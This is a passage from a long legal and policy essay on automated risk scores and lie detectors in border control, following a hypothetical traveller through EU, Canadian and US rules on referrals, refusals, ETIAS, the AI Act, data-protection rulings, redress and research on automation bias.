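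Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik object that iBorderCtrl treated deception as a sign of guilt. Many lies are not serious. A traveller may, for example, lie out of embarrassment about something that has no bearing on entry. The more such lies the detector finds, the less useful a correct flag is to the guard.

The time spent on referrals also adds up. If every second-line check took forty minutes, as Daniela's did, and occupied one officer, 269 referrals per 1,000 travellers would take up about 179 hours of officers' time. The independent guard's referrals would take up about 46 hours. The same travellers may also be delayed repeatedly, because a detector that misreads someone's face on one trip will probably misread it on the next.

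An authority that wants to refuse entry needs much more evidence. To raise the probability that a flagged traveller is lying from 14 percent to 90 percent, the second-line check would have to find something about 57 times as common among liars as among truthful people. A hidden package might meet that standard, but another nervous answer would not.

The referral should count as further evidence only if the guard at the booth had their own reasons for suspicion. If that guard just followed the flag, the chance that the traveller is lying is still 14 percent. A second-line officer who mistakes the referral for an independent judgement, as reliable as that of the guard in the first row of the table, would put the chance at 32 percent.

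## What the law requires of the guard

European law requires much more of an authority that refuses entry than of a guard who orders a second-line check. The authority must give its reasons in writing, while the guard must give the traveller written information about the check but doesn't have to explain why he or she chose that traveller. Most of the laws on automated screening apply before either decision, and several require somebody other than the guard at the booth to make an independent judgement.

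### Precise reasons for a refusal

Article 6 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Schengen Borders Code, lists what visitors from outside the EU need for a stay of up to 90 days in any 180-day period. They need a valid travel document and, depending on their nationality, a visa. They must justify the purpose and conditions of the stay and have enough money for it. They must not have an alert for refusal of entry in the Schengen Information System, a database that police and border authorities share, or be considered a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. Many visitors now also have to give biometric data for the EU's electronic register of border crossings.

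The authorities must refuse entry to a visitor who fails any of these conditions, unless an exception applies, such as humanitarian grounds. Article 14 requires any refusal to be made through "a substantiated decision stating the precise reasons", on a standard form that the traveller receives. National law determines who may make that decision, so the guard who questioned the traveller is not always the person who signs the form.

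If someone wrote "risk score 71, threshold 65" on Daniela's form, those numbers would not identify a condition that she fails to meet. No condition requires a low score, and the form does not list a high score as a ground. Guards can also check most of the conditions without predicting anything, for example whether the passport is valid.

The condition on threats comes closest to what a risk score estimates. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in *E.P.* (C-380/18, 2019), a case about a visitor whom the Dutch authorities told to leave because of a suspected drug offence. The court ruled that authorities may act on a suspicion before a conviction, but only if the suspected offence is serious enough and they have "consistent, objective and specific evidence" for it. The case concerned a stay that had already begun, but the same condition applies at the border.

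A risk score is weak evidence about an individual traveller. Daniela did book late, but the 30 points she got for it reflect what officials believe about other people who book late. Article 4 of the Code also requires authorities to take decisions "on an individual basis". A score could therefore hardly ever justify a refusal on its own, even if it were highly predictive.

A risk score can still lead to a refusal. Suppose Daniela's cousin had not answered the phone, and she had no messages or address to show. The guard could then have concluded that she had not justified the purpose of her stay, and the form would have cited that condition. The reason would be genuine, but the form would not mention the score. Yet a traveller with equally little evidence and no flag might have been let in because nobody asked for it. The Code regulates the reason for a refusal but has few rules on what leads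 a guard to look for one.

A guard may not skip questions because a traveller has a low risk score. With few exceptions, Article 8 requires a thorough check of every visitor from outside the EU on entry, including the purpose of the stay and the means to pay for it. Countries may let frequent travellers skip those two subjects, but only in voluntary programmes whose staff have vetted each member beforehand. The guard in command may also relax checks temporarily when unforeseeable traffic overwhelms a crossing. Neither rule covers an unvetted traveller whom software has rated as low risk. This is presumably part of what the TRESSPASS project meant when it found no comprehensive legal basis for its system.

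The Code allows authorities to check passenger data against databases before a traveller arrives, as long as guards compare the data with the travel document at the crossing. Such advance checks may become more common. Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app* reports that the European Parliament and the member states have provisionally agreed on an optional app that travellers could use to send data ahead for preliminary border checks. The system would start operating four years after the law enters into force.

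### Guards who supervise gates

Machines may carry out most of the thorough check, but a guard formally authorises each entry, even at an e-gate. Under Article 8b of the Schengen Borders Code, travellers can use a self-service system if they have a suitable passport and are already in the electronic register. A guard monitors the results and, "taking into account those results", authorises the entry or refers the traveller to a guard for further checks.

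The supervising guard must refer a traveller for further checks if the results show that the traveller fails an entry condition, cast doubt on the traveller's identity or indicate a threat. The guard must also do so "in the case of doubt". A flag based on a risk score would presumably count as doubt, though the Code does not mention such scores. The supervising guard may also refer a traveller for their own reasons, even if the system raised no concern. Only the guard who carries out the further checks can dismiss a concern the system raised.

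This is a sensible precaution, because the supervisor has not spoken to the traveller. But what happens to a traveller flagged by mistake then depends on whether the next guard has time to listen.

Supervisors must also detect "inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use" of the equipment. The Code requires enough staff but does not limit how many gates one guard may supervise. If one guard supervised ten gates and each handled a traveller every 30 seconds, the guard would have three seconds per traveller but would still, in law, have authorised every entry.

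### Passenger data and the analyst's review

For air passengers in the EU, the first person to judge an automated match is usually an analyst. The Passenger Name Record Directive (EU) 2016/681 allows each country's Passenger Information Unit to compare booking data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), says these criteria draw on criminal investigations and intelligence and pick out passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles". The criteria resemble the scenarios in Canada's air programme.

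The Directive permits this only to combat terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights organisation's challenge to Belgium's version of the rules, the CJEU held that this list of purposes is exhaustive, so countries may not use the data to improve border control in general or to combat illegal immigration. Helping others to enter illegally can count as serious crime, but planning to overstay does not. If Daniela's airport were in the EU, the unit could not use her late booking to estimate whether she would leave on time.

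European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* points to the rule in Article 6 that staff must individually review each positive match "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the case on only after this review. Under Article 7(6), the authorities that receive the case may not rely only on the automated processing to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects that person.

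Formally, this gives the traveller two human judgements. The analyst makes the first without meeting the traveller, and the guard who makes the second may not know how thorough the first was. The analyst and the guard could easily each treat the other as the real safeguard.

The CJEU noted that automated processing relies on unverified data and that at least five of every six people it identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly matched. The judges still considered the system suitable for its purpose, but held that this suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the analysts' verification. A country whose analysts approved matches without examining them would therefore lose a central part of the legal case for screening passengers.

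The judgment requires each unit to have clear and objective criteria that help staff reviewing a match decide whether, and to what extent, it concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. Staff must keep records so that others can check that their work is lawful. If the analyst and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the analyst's result.

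Daniela's analyst would probably not meet this standard. The Court requires a positive reason to think that the person may be involved in a serious offence, but the analyst left the flag in place after finding nothing to explain the booking. The guard can therefore infer from the flag only that nobody found an innocent explanation, whereas a flag upheld by the kind of review the Court describes would mean that someone had found a ground for suspicion.

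If the analyst confirms a match and the guard disagrees after talking to the traveller, the preference for human review does not settle whose judgment prevails, because both were made by humans. The guard's powers under the Schengen Borders Code do not change, so a guard who is satisfied that the traveller meets the entry conditions can presumably still admit them, unless another authority has grounds to intervene.

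The Court also reasoned that the word *pre-determined* rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, particularly the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* highlights this passage and its reference to the opinion of the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser. The judges were also concerned about opacity, because an analyst has little to review if nobody can work out why a program produced a match.

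The implications for a system that learns from old data and then stays fixed are less clear. Staff could approve its weights before anyone uses it, and the program would not change them afterwards, which seems to satisfy the words about modification. But a fixed neural network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the argument from opacity applies to it too. A system like iBorderCtrl's, whose analytics tool searched for new patterns that the risk tool could use, would need at least a person to approve each change. That approval would be of little use if the person could not understand what the change did.

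### ETIAS

ETIAS, the planned EU travel authorisation, would extend screening to illegal immigration. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, its screening rules compare applications with risk indicators. An indicator combines characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. A Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators based on risks that the European Commission has identified. The indicators may never rely on sex or age alone, or use characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion.

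Paraguayans do not need a visa for a short visit to the Schengen area, so Daniela would have to apply for a travel authorisation before flying there. If none of the checks produced a hit, software would issue the authorisation without anyone reading her application. If she matched an indicator combining nationality, age range and occupation, the Central Unit would first check that the hit was real, and the case would then go to the National Unit of the responsible country.

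That unit may never refuse an application automatically because of a risk indicator. Article 26 requires it to assess the risk individually in every case. Software can therefore approve an application by itself, but only a person can refuse one. Mondo's *ETIAS mijenja putovanja u EU* reports that most applications should take a few minutes, though some could take up to 30 days.

When the National Unit doubts whether it has enough reason to refuse an authorisation, it can issue one with a flag that recommends a second-line check. Article 36 calls this a recommendation, but under Article 47 the border authorities "shall proceed" to the check when they see the flag. The guard at the booth therefore doesn't decide whether to refer a flagged traveller. The National Unit has already decided, perhaps months earlier and in another country, because the evidence was inconclusive.

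This arrangement has an advantage over a bare score because the National Unit must record why it added the flag, along with any information relevant to the second-line check. The guards who carry out that check may read this record, so they can ask about the actual concern. The unit may also add a flag in the traveller's favour, which shows that staff have examined a hit and found it false or no ground for refusal. If guards look at this flag, it could spare people with common names or unlucky combinations of characteristics the same questions on every trip.

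An authorisation will not guarantee entry. According to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, border police will still check the passport and the other conditions for entry. A guard can therefore refuse someone the National Unit approved, but only for a reason the Schengen Borders Code allows.

Admitting a traveller who lacks a required authorisation is much harder, because once the system is fully in force, that traveller fails an entry condition. The Maltese data protection authority IDPC (2026) explains that during a grace period, guards will admit such a traveller on the first visit if everything else is in order, but refuse them on the next. The refusal form will then give a precise reason, the missing authorisation. If the traveller has none because a National Unit considered them a risk, the guard will be enforcing the unit's assessment and may have no opportunity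 to correct it, even if the traveller's answers at the booth are convincing.

None of this applies yet, because as of December 2026 ETIAS was not operating and had no official launch date. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had put off the launch indefinitely. According to Kurir, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the member states in an October letter that ETIAS would start in 2027. N1's *Putovanja Evropom u 2027. godini donose nova pravila* gives the same year.

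National officials expect different launch dates. The Polish government adopted its implementing bill on 10 November and expects a launch between April and June, according to a newspaper report cited in Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. Denis Kukec, a Croatian border official quoted by Mondo, doubts that April is possible, because of problems collecting the €20 fee from people outside the EU. He thinks the autumn or the end of 2027 is more realistic. His caution seems reasonable, since the target has moved several times from the original date of November 2023.

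### When the score is itself the decision

Under these laws, a guard or an official decides and the software only assists. The CJEU questioned that distinction in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision.

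Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The judges held that producing the score can itself be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that had asked for guidance said banks almost always refused applicants whose score was too low. The judges also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the company that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the bank would not be able to.

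*SCHUFA* has an obvious parallel in the work of a border guard, but whether its reasoning applies there depends first on which data protection law governs the check. For ordinary immigration checks this is generally the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead when police or border authorities process data to prevent or investigate crime, including in the crime-related work of Passenger Information Units. Article 11 of that Directive contains a ban similar to the GDPR's, limited to decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The Court of Justice did not interpret Article 11 in *SCHUFA*, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to it.

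Both laws allow exceptions. EU or national legislation can authorise a fully automated decision if it includes suitable safeguards, which under the Law Enforcement Directive must at least include a right to human intervention. A government could therefore respond to a *SCHUFA* challenge by passing a law. The Passenger Name Record Directive and the ETIAS Regulation, by contrast, require a person to examine adverse results. *SCHUFA* would matter under those two laws mainly if that examination turned out to be a formality. In joint guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

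If Daniela's airport were in the EU and the GDPR applied, she would face two difficulties. The first is that an analyst looked at her case before she landed, so the authorities could argue that the flag was not solely automated. She could reply that the analyst added nothing. The second, harder difficulty is the effect on her. She lost forty minutes, and a court might well find that this is not comparable to losing a loan. She would have a better case if she had missed a connecting flight, or if the same flag had stopped her on every trip.

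Even a court that accepted both points would have to decide whether the guard drew strongly on the flag. A guard who refers every flagged traveller resembles the banks in SCHUFA, but a court could not tell from referral rates alone whether the guard listened to the travellers or merely confirmed the score. It would need to know what guards do when a traveller's answers contradict the flag.

The argument is weaker still for refusals of entry. If guards admit most flagged travellers after a second-line check, the score strongly influences who gets checked but not who gets in. *SCHUFA* fits best where no one examines the score before it takes effect and the delay alone does serious harm. The Dutch visa system may be an example, since a high score can lead to an investigation that delays an application for months. Whether it meets the Court's test would depend on how much besides the score officials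 consider before starting an investigation.

### The AI Act

*SCHUFA* helps a traveller only after a border check, if at all. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the tools before they are used. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that authorities use to assess the risk of irregular migration, or a security or health risk, posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered a member state. It also includes "polygraphs or similar tools" in migration and border control, which would cover a detector like iBorderCtrl's. High-risk systems are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions applies to workplaces and schools but not to borders.

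Providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that a tool performs only a minor task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it could not apply to an AI system that scores travellers individually.

A more important limit at the border is that the Act applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that simply executes rules written entirely by people. The scoring system may fall outside the Act if officials used their own judgment to give Daniela's late booking 30 points, but it would probably fall within the Act if a program learned the same 30 points from past cases. The guard would see the same score of 71 in both cases. *Ligue des droits humains* gives authorities a reason to use rules written by people, which are the most likely to fall outside the Act's oversight duties. The ETIAS screening rules could raise the same question, depending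 on how the Central Unit derives its indicators.

Where the Act does apply, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, the authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

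Article 14 requires more than a general statement that the guard has the last word. A screen that showed only a score of 0.3, with no way to find out what it meant, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to make the output interpretable. A rule that forbade guards to override a flag would conflict with the article unless someone else had that power. Experiments are needed to find out whether guards who know about automation bias resist it.

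Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but this may not give guards the figure they need most. An authority could meet its training duty by teaching guards a laboratory accuracy, such as the 2018 detector's 75 percent, instead of the much lower predictive value. Guards would then trust flags far too much.

These requirements do not apply yet either. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including border risk assessment and lie detection, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

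Some border systems may have longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave AI components of the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 if they entered service before 2 August 2027.

### Officers in Canada and the United States

Canadian law divides the power to turn someone away more visibly. A second official reviews an officer's report of inadmissibility and can order removal only where the regulations allow it. Under section 33 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the officer needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" the facts. The Act also expressly permits officers to use an automated system to make a decision or carry out an examination, if the minister has made the system available to them. A Canadian officer who relied heavily on a compliance score would therefore not breach a general ban like the one in the GDPR, but the decision would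 still have to be reasonable if a court reviewed it.

In the United States, an officer can order a foreigner removed without a hearing before a judge if the foreigner lacks valid documents or has tried to enter by fraud. A supervisor has to approve the order, and people who fear persecution go through a separate screening. In most other cases, the officer has to send a traveller to an immigration judge unless the traveller is "clearly and beyond a doubt entitled to be admitted". The traveller has the burden of proof, so an officer with a risk score needs only a doubt to withhold admission. Daniela could face such a doubt because of a ticket her cousin bought, and she would have to dispel it without knowing its source.

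## What the traveller is told and can challenge

Visitors can appeal if European border authorities refuse them entry, but not if a guard refers them for further checks and later admits them, even if a score caused a delay that spoiled the trip. Travellers can still ask questions, withhold information or complain at several points between booking a ticket and going home. But they rarely know that a score exists, so they seldom know what to ask about.

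### Before the journey

The GDPR requires an authority that collects data from someone to explain what it will use the data for. If it will use the data to make a fully automated decision with serious effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. An authority that gets the data from an airline has similar duties, unless legislation expressly provides for the transfer and protects the passenger's interests. Where the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, as in most passenger screening for crime, general information on a website may be enough.

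Such a notice can easily reach the wrong person. Daniela's cousin bought her ticket, so the cousin saw any information about border screening on the booking page. Daniela would not have learned much from it anyway, because a typical notice might mention that authorities analyse booking data but is unlikely to mention that a ticket bought by someone else adds 25 points.

The traveller can't withhold much at this stage. A passenger can keep booking data from the authorities only by not flying. When ETIAS starts, anyone who leaves a compulsory question unanswered will not get an authorisation, and a visitor who refuses to give biometric data for the EU's register of border crossings already fails an entry condition. Travellers can complain about the data to the national data protection authority, which can investigate but cannot get them onto a plane.

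From December 2027, the AI Act will require authorities to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Authorities will also have to register such systems in an EU database, but the entries on migration and border control will go into a non-public section.

### At the booth

Visitors may refuse to answer a guard, but they have to justify their trip, so in the Schengen area silence can lead to refusal of entry. Canadian law requires people applying to enter to answer truthfully, and a lie about something important can make a foreigner inadmissible for five years. In the United States, officers can delay a citizen who stays silent but cannot refuse them entry. A foreign visitor who stays silent may be refused entry. Travellers there have no right to a lawyer during primary or secondary inspection unless they are in custody and have become the focus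 of a criminal investigation.

Some travellers have even less choice. Yang and colleagues report that border officers often require asylum seekers and other vulnerable people to hand over their phones, and use their social media posts, payments and locations to assess risk. Asylum seekers can hardly refuse, because they are asking the officers' country for protection.

During an interview with a machine, a camera can assess a traveller's face without the traveller realising. The AI Act generally requires users of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. While the Act was still a draft, the legal website AI Regulation pointed to an exemption for some tools that the law permits for fighting crime, and said it was unclear when travellers would learn that a lie detector was in use. The final text extends that exemption to emotion recognition.

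The guard could tell the traveller about the flag, but the Schengen Borders Code does not require it. Daniela might have thought her guard was making small talk when asking who had paid for her ticket.

### When the guard refers the traveller

Visitors at a second-line check should be told its purpose and procedure, either in writing in a language they can reasonably be expected to understand or in another effective way. They may also ask for the guards' names or service numbers, the name of the crossing point and the date, and for a private room if there is one.

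These details help a traveller complain about a guard who was rude or searched a bag roughly, but they do little to show why the guard chose that traveller. Travellers can learn from a leaflet that the check is meant to verify the conditions of entry, but everyone in the room can receive the same leaflet, so it doesn't give the reason for choosing a particular person.

The CJEU dealt with this gap in *Zakaria* (C-23/12, 2013), where a traveller whom Latvian guards had admitted complained about how they had treated him during the check. The court held that the Code obliges countries to provide an appeal only against refusals of entry. Guards must still respect travellers' dignity, and national law must offer some remedy if they do not.

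The same applies to Daniela. She has no form, no stated reason and, formally, no adverse decision. If she misses a connecting flight, she could try to claim compensation under national law, but she would probably have to show that the guard acted unlawfully, and a referral based on a false positive is usually lawful. She can complain to the border police, or to an ombudsman where one is responsible, but they may well reply that the guard followed procedure.

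A challenge to the selection criteria themselves is more likely to succeed. Mpanzu Bamenga, a Dutch local politician whom border police had picked out at Eindhoven airport, sued the state together with Amnesty International and other organisations. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in The Hague banned the border police from using race when selecting travellers from other Schengen countries for certain checks. The claimants did not have to show that a particular referral had led to a refusal. But they knew what they were contesting, because the police had openly defended ethnicity as a possible part of a profile. Travellers facing a secret score would find it much harder to bring such a case.

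### After a refusal

A refused visitor is formally in a better position. Along with the form, the authority must provide contact points where the visitor can find out who may represent them. National law determines who hears the appeal. The refusal takes effect immediately and an appeal does not suspend it, so most people must argue their case from abroad.

A traveller who wins the appeal is entitled to have the record corrected, but compensation depends on national law. The EU's register keeps refusals for three years, so a guard in another country may see an uncorrected entry on the traveller's next trip.

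An appeal deals only with the reason on the form. If the authority had refused Daniela entry because she couldn't show where she would stay, a court would examine whether she had justified her visit, but would not need to ask why the guard had questioned her so closely.

ETIAS applicants will be able to appeal in the country whose National Unit refused them, and must receive the grounds for refusal. An appeal at least allows the unit's assessment to be reviewed, but it will come too late for someone with a flight in a few days.

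Outside Europe, some people leave with little or nothing to appeal. A foreigner who withdraws an application to enter Canada leaves without a decision on it, which is what a court could most easily have reviewed. In the United States, an order of removal without a hearing usually bars the person from returning for five years, and the courts can review little beyond the person's identity and status.

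### After admission

Once Daniela is through, she can ask the authority for her data. If the GDPR applies, the authority normally has a month to answer, which is longer than her three-week visit. She can also demand that it correct anything inaccurate, but her data is accurate. She did book four days before departure, her cousin did pay, and she did take that route. She disputes what the software inferred from those facts, and a right to correct data is of little help with that.

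The most detailed European ruling on explaining such conclusions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

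An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm owed her more information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, rejected her application because it considered the firm's answer sufficient, so she went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert thought she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, to check that the firm was telling the truth.

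The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that standard. A national court could find it sufficient for a firm to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

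An explanation of this kind would suit Daniela well. She scored 71, and the threshold was 65. She would have scored 41 without the points for the late booking, 46 without those for her cousin buying the ticket, and 55 without those for the route, so removing any one of the three would have prevented the flag. She could understand this in a minute, and next time she could buy her own ticket or at least bring the receipt.

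But she may not be entitled to it. The judgment covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so she would first have to persuade a court, using the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that the flag was itself the decision. This could also take years. The judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in the customer's favour, and the case still had to go back to a court in Vienna.

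Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an authority makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human made the decision. The affected person can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused visitor could thus learn of a score that the refusal form leaves out.

The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refusal of entry would normally qualify, but forty minutes in a side room probably would not. Even after a refusal, the authority could argue that it refused entry because of a missing hotel booking and used the score only to choose whom to question. The right also does not cover scores that fall outside the Act because people wrote all the rules, and other legislation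 can restrict it. Because the right depends on the rules for high-risk systems, travellers probably cannot use it before December 2027.

### The American redress programme

The United States has a central office for travellers with repeated trouble, the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). It accepts complaints from citizens and foreigners whom officials have delayed, sent to secondary inspection, or stopped from boarding or entering. Travellers describe what happened and send copies of their identity documents. Staff pass the case to the agencies concerned, which can correct a record. The traveller eventually receives a letter and a redress number. Using the number in later bookings helps officials tell the traveller apart from someone with a similar name.

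This is a good remedy for mistaken identity. The department says that about 2 percent of applicants or fewer have any connection to the terrorist watchlist. That figure does not separate the other applicants into those who had a name like someone else's and those who resembled a risk profile. A redress number can establish that Daniela is not another Daniela Rojas, but it cannot remove the 30 points added to a risk score for a late booking.

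Applicants also learn little about the cause. Officials normally neither confirm nor deny in the letter that someone is on a watchlist. A federal court found the earlier procedure for the No Fly List unconstitutional, and since 2015 citizens and permanent residents whom the list keeps off planes have been able to find out that they are on it and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. Foreign visitors do not have these rights. Customs and Border Protection lets people request the booking data it holds on them, but not the risk assessments that its Automated Targeting System makes from those data.

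### The case for secrecy

Authorities keep such assessments secret mainly because people who know the indicators can avoid them. This is a serious argument, because the explanation that would help Daniela most would help a smuggler just as much. Someone who knew all the points in her case could keep the late booking and the third-party purchase, which together come to 55, and change only the route. Lie detectors have a similar weakness. In a review cited by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the US National Research Council warned that people can use mental or physical means to manipulate the signals a polygraph measures.

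The strength of the argument depends on the information. A smuggler can easily change a booking date but not an age or nationality, although a criminal organisation can choose its couriers by age and nationality. Such an organisation would benefit most from knowing the weights and thresholds. Knowing that a score exists would help it much less, since anyone planning a serious crime will assume that the authorities analyse passenger data.

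Secrecy also puts honest travellers at a disadvantage compared with organised criminals. A group that sends many couriers can work out some of the indicators by observing whom the guards stop, although it loses a few couriers in the process. Someone who flies every other year to see a cousin makes too few trips to do the same.

Officials may have reasons for secrecy other than preventing evasion, as the dispute over iBorderCtrl shows. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the documents on the project's authorisation and those produced during it. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, released one document in full and part of another, according to *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* by ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression.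 The agency withheld the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

Breyer sued in March 2019. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, decided *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (T-158/19) in December 2021, more than two years after the project ended. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, he partly won because the agency had never answered his request for the authorisation documents and had withheld general discussion that would apply to any system of this kind. The judges also held that a document does not become secret merely because the project partners marked it confidential.

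But they let the agency withhold details of the technology and assessments of the legal and ethical implications of iBorderCtrl itself, as opposed to lie detection in general. According to Breyer's own account, the withheld passages cover false positives, the risk of stigmatising groups, and the Risk Based Assessment Tool that produced the traveller's score.

He appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P), but it found mistakes in the General Court's reasoning, as the law firm De Bandt explains in *Breyer Case*. The General Court had relied on the right of EU institutions and governments to ask for the project's results, but they must keep what they receive confidential, so this does not satisfy the public's interest. It had also relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights, but that duty does not prove that they complied with it, and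 the public may have an interest in checking. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had added those arguments only for completeness.

Patrick Breyer still counted the result as progress. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he read the ruling to mean that agencies may withhold only the tools and technologies developed in a project, that results are not automatically trade secrets, and that the public can have access even while research continues. ARTICLE 19 objected that the courts had postponed democratic scrutiny until the research was over. That objection has some force, because by then the designers have already chosen the indicators and weights.

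Full disclosure might also have revealed less than Breyer hoped. He says the European Commission admitted, in reply to his parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated the detector's error rate or whether it was higher for some groups. If so, the blacked-out passages did not contain the error rate, the figure that guards and travellers need most. The law he used gives a right of access only to EU citizens and people who live in the EU, so Daniela could not have insisted on seeing even the released documents.

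### Showing the secret to someone else

One way to reconcile secrecy with a fair challenge is to show the information to an independent body. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must submit them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

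Border authorities would more often cite public security, which the judgment does not address. The GDPR lets governments restrict the right of access by law for that purpose, but a restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must leave the essence of the right intact. A blanket ban on explaining border scores would be hard to defend under those conditions. A rule that kept the weights secret but let travellers find out which of their data had affected the score might meet them.

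In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case closer to border checks, the CJEU held that during the administrative procedure, authorities do not have to reveal the criteria for screening passengers. But they must enable a person to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that the person can decide whether to go to court. In court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the person concerned, unless state security is at risk.

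People can also ask a data protection authority to check police data they are not allowed to see. The authority may tell them only that it has carried out the necessary checks. The CJEU ruled in 2023, in a Belgian case (C-333/22), that the person must be able to challenge this answer in court, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the check was thorough.

Someone has to start each of these procedures, and a traveller who does not know about the flag has no reason to. Similarly, Yang and colleagues argue that legal remedies are harder to reach and less effective when the reasons stay secret. For referrals, inspections that do not wait for a complaint are more promising, such as the Canadian watchdog's review of discrimination risks in passenger targeting. An inspector with access to the records can count how often each indicator leads to a stop that finds nothing, which Daniela could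 not learn from her own case even if the authority gave her the whole file.

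## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case and control the advice participants see, so they can tell whether someone weighs a machine's advice or merely follows it. Few of these experiments have involved border guards. Most recruited members of the public to match faces or judge written statements, and the advice was usually a label such as "different people" instead of a risk score.

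### Professionals who ignore the advice

Two older experiments on credibility assessment, or judging whether someone is telling the truth, most closely resemble the work at the booth. Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, had students and law enforcement officers judge recorded interviews involving high-stakes lies, using a decision aid. Both groups became more accurate. The students relied on the aid more than the officers did, but both frequently discounted its recommendations.

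The experiment tested a theory that a sophisticated aid is most useful to an experienced user. The officers did not benefit more than the students, which counts against the theory. The officers also often did not look at the aid's explanation when its result contradicted their own assessment. If a border authority puts explanations behind an extra click, guards might skip them when they would be most useful.

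In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) studied 178 experts, 134 from the American Polygraph Association and 44 from the border agency Frontex. Each expert made a judgement about deception, which a credibility assessment system immediately contradicted. The researchers suspected that experts see such a contradiction as a threat to their competence and become defensive. Earlier research had found that people are less defensive after an exercise that affirms them in an unrelated area, so the team tried such an exercise before the task.

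The exercise made the experts more objective about the system but no more accurate. The design suggests that the system contradicted everyone regardless of their answer. If so, its advice contained no information, and being more open to it could not have improved their accuracy. The experiment does suggest that a guard may dismiss a flag out of wounded pride. This is the opposite of automation bias, but neither reaction depends on whether the flag is correct.

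Novices seem to use such tools differently. *User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection* describes a prototype that analysed speech and movement. The novices mostly turned to the system when they were unsure of their own judgement. They became better at catching lies, and would have done even better if they had followed more of its recommendations.

### Accusing someone of lying

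Guards who follow a flag may treat travellers as liars when they would otherwise have believed them. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens among lay people. They first asked volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a language model to tell the two apart. The model classified 66.9 percent of the statements correctly.

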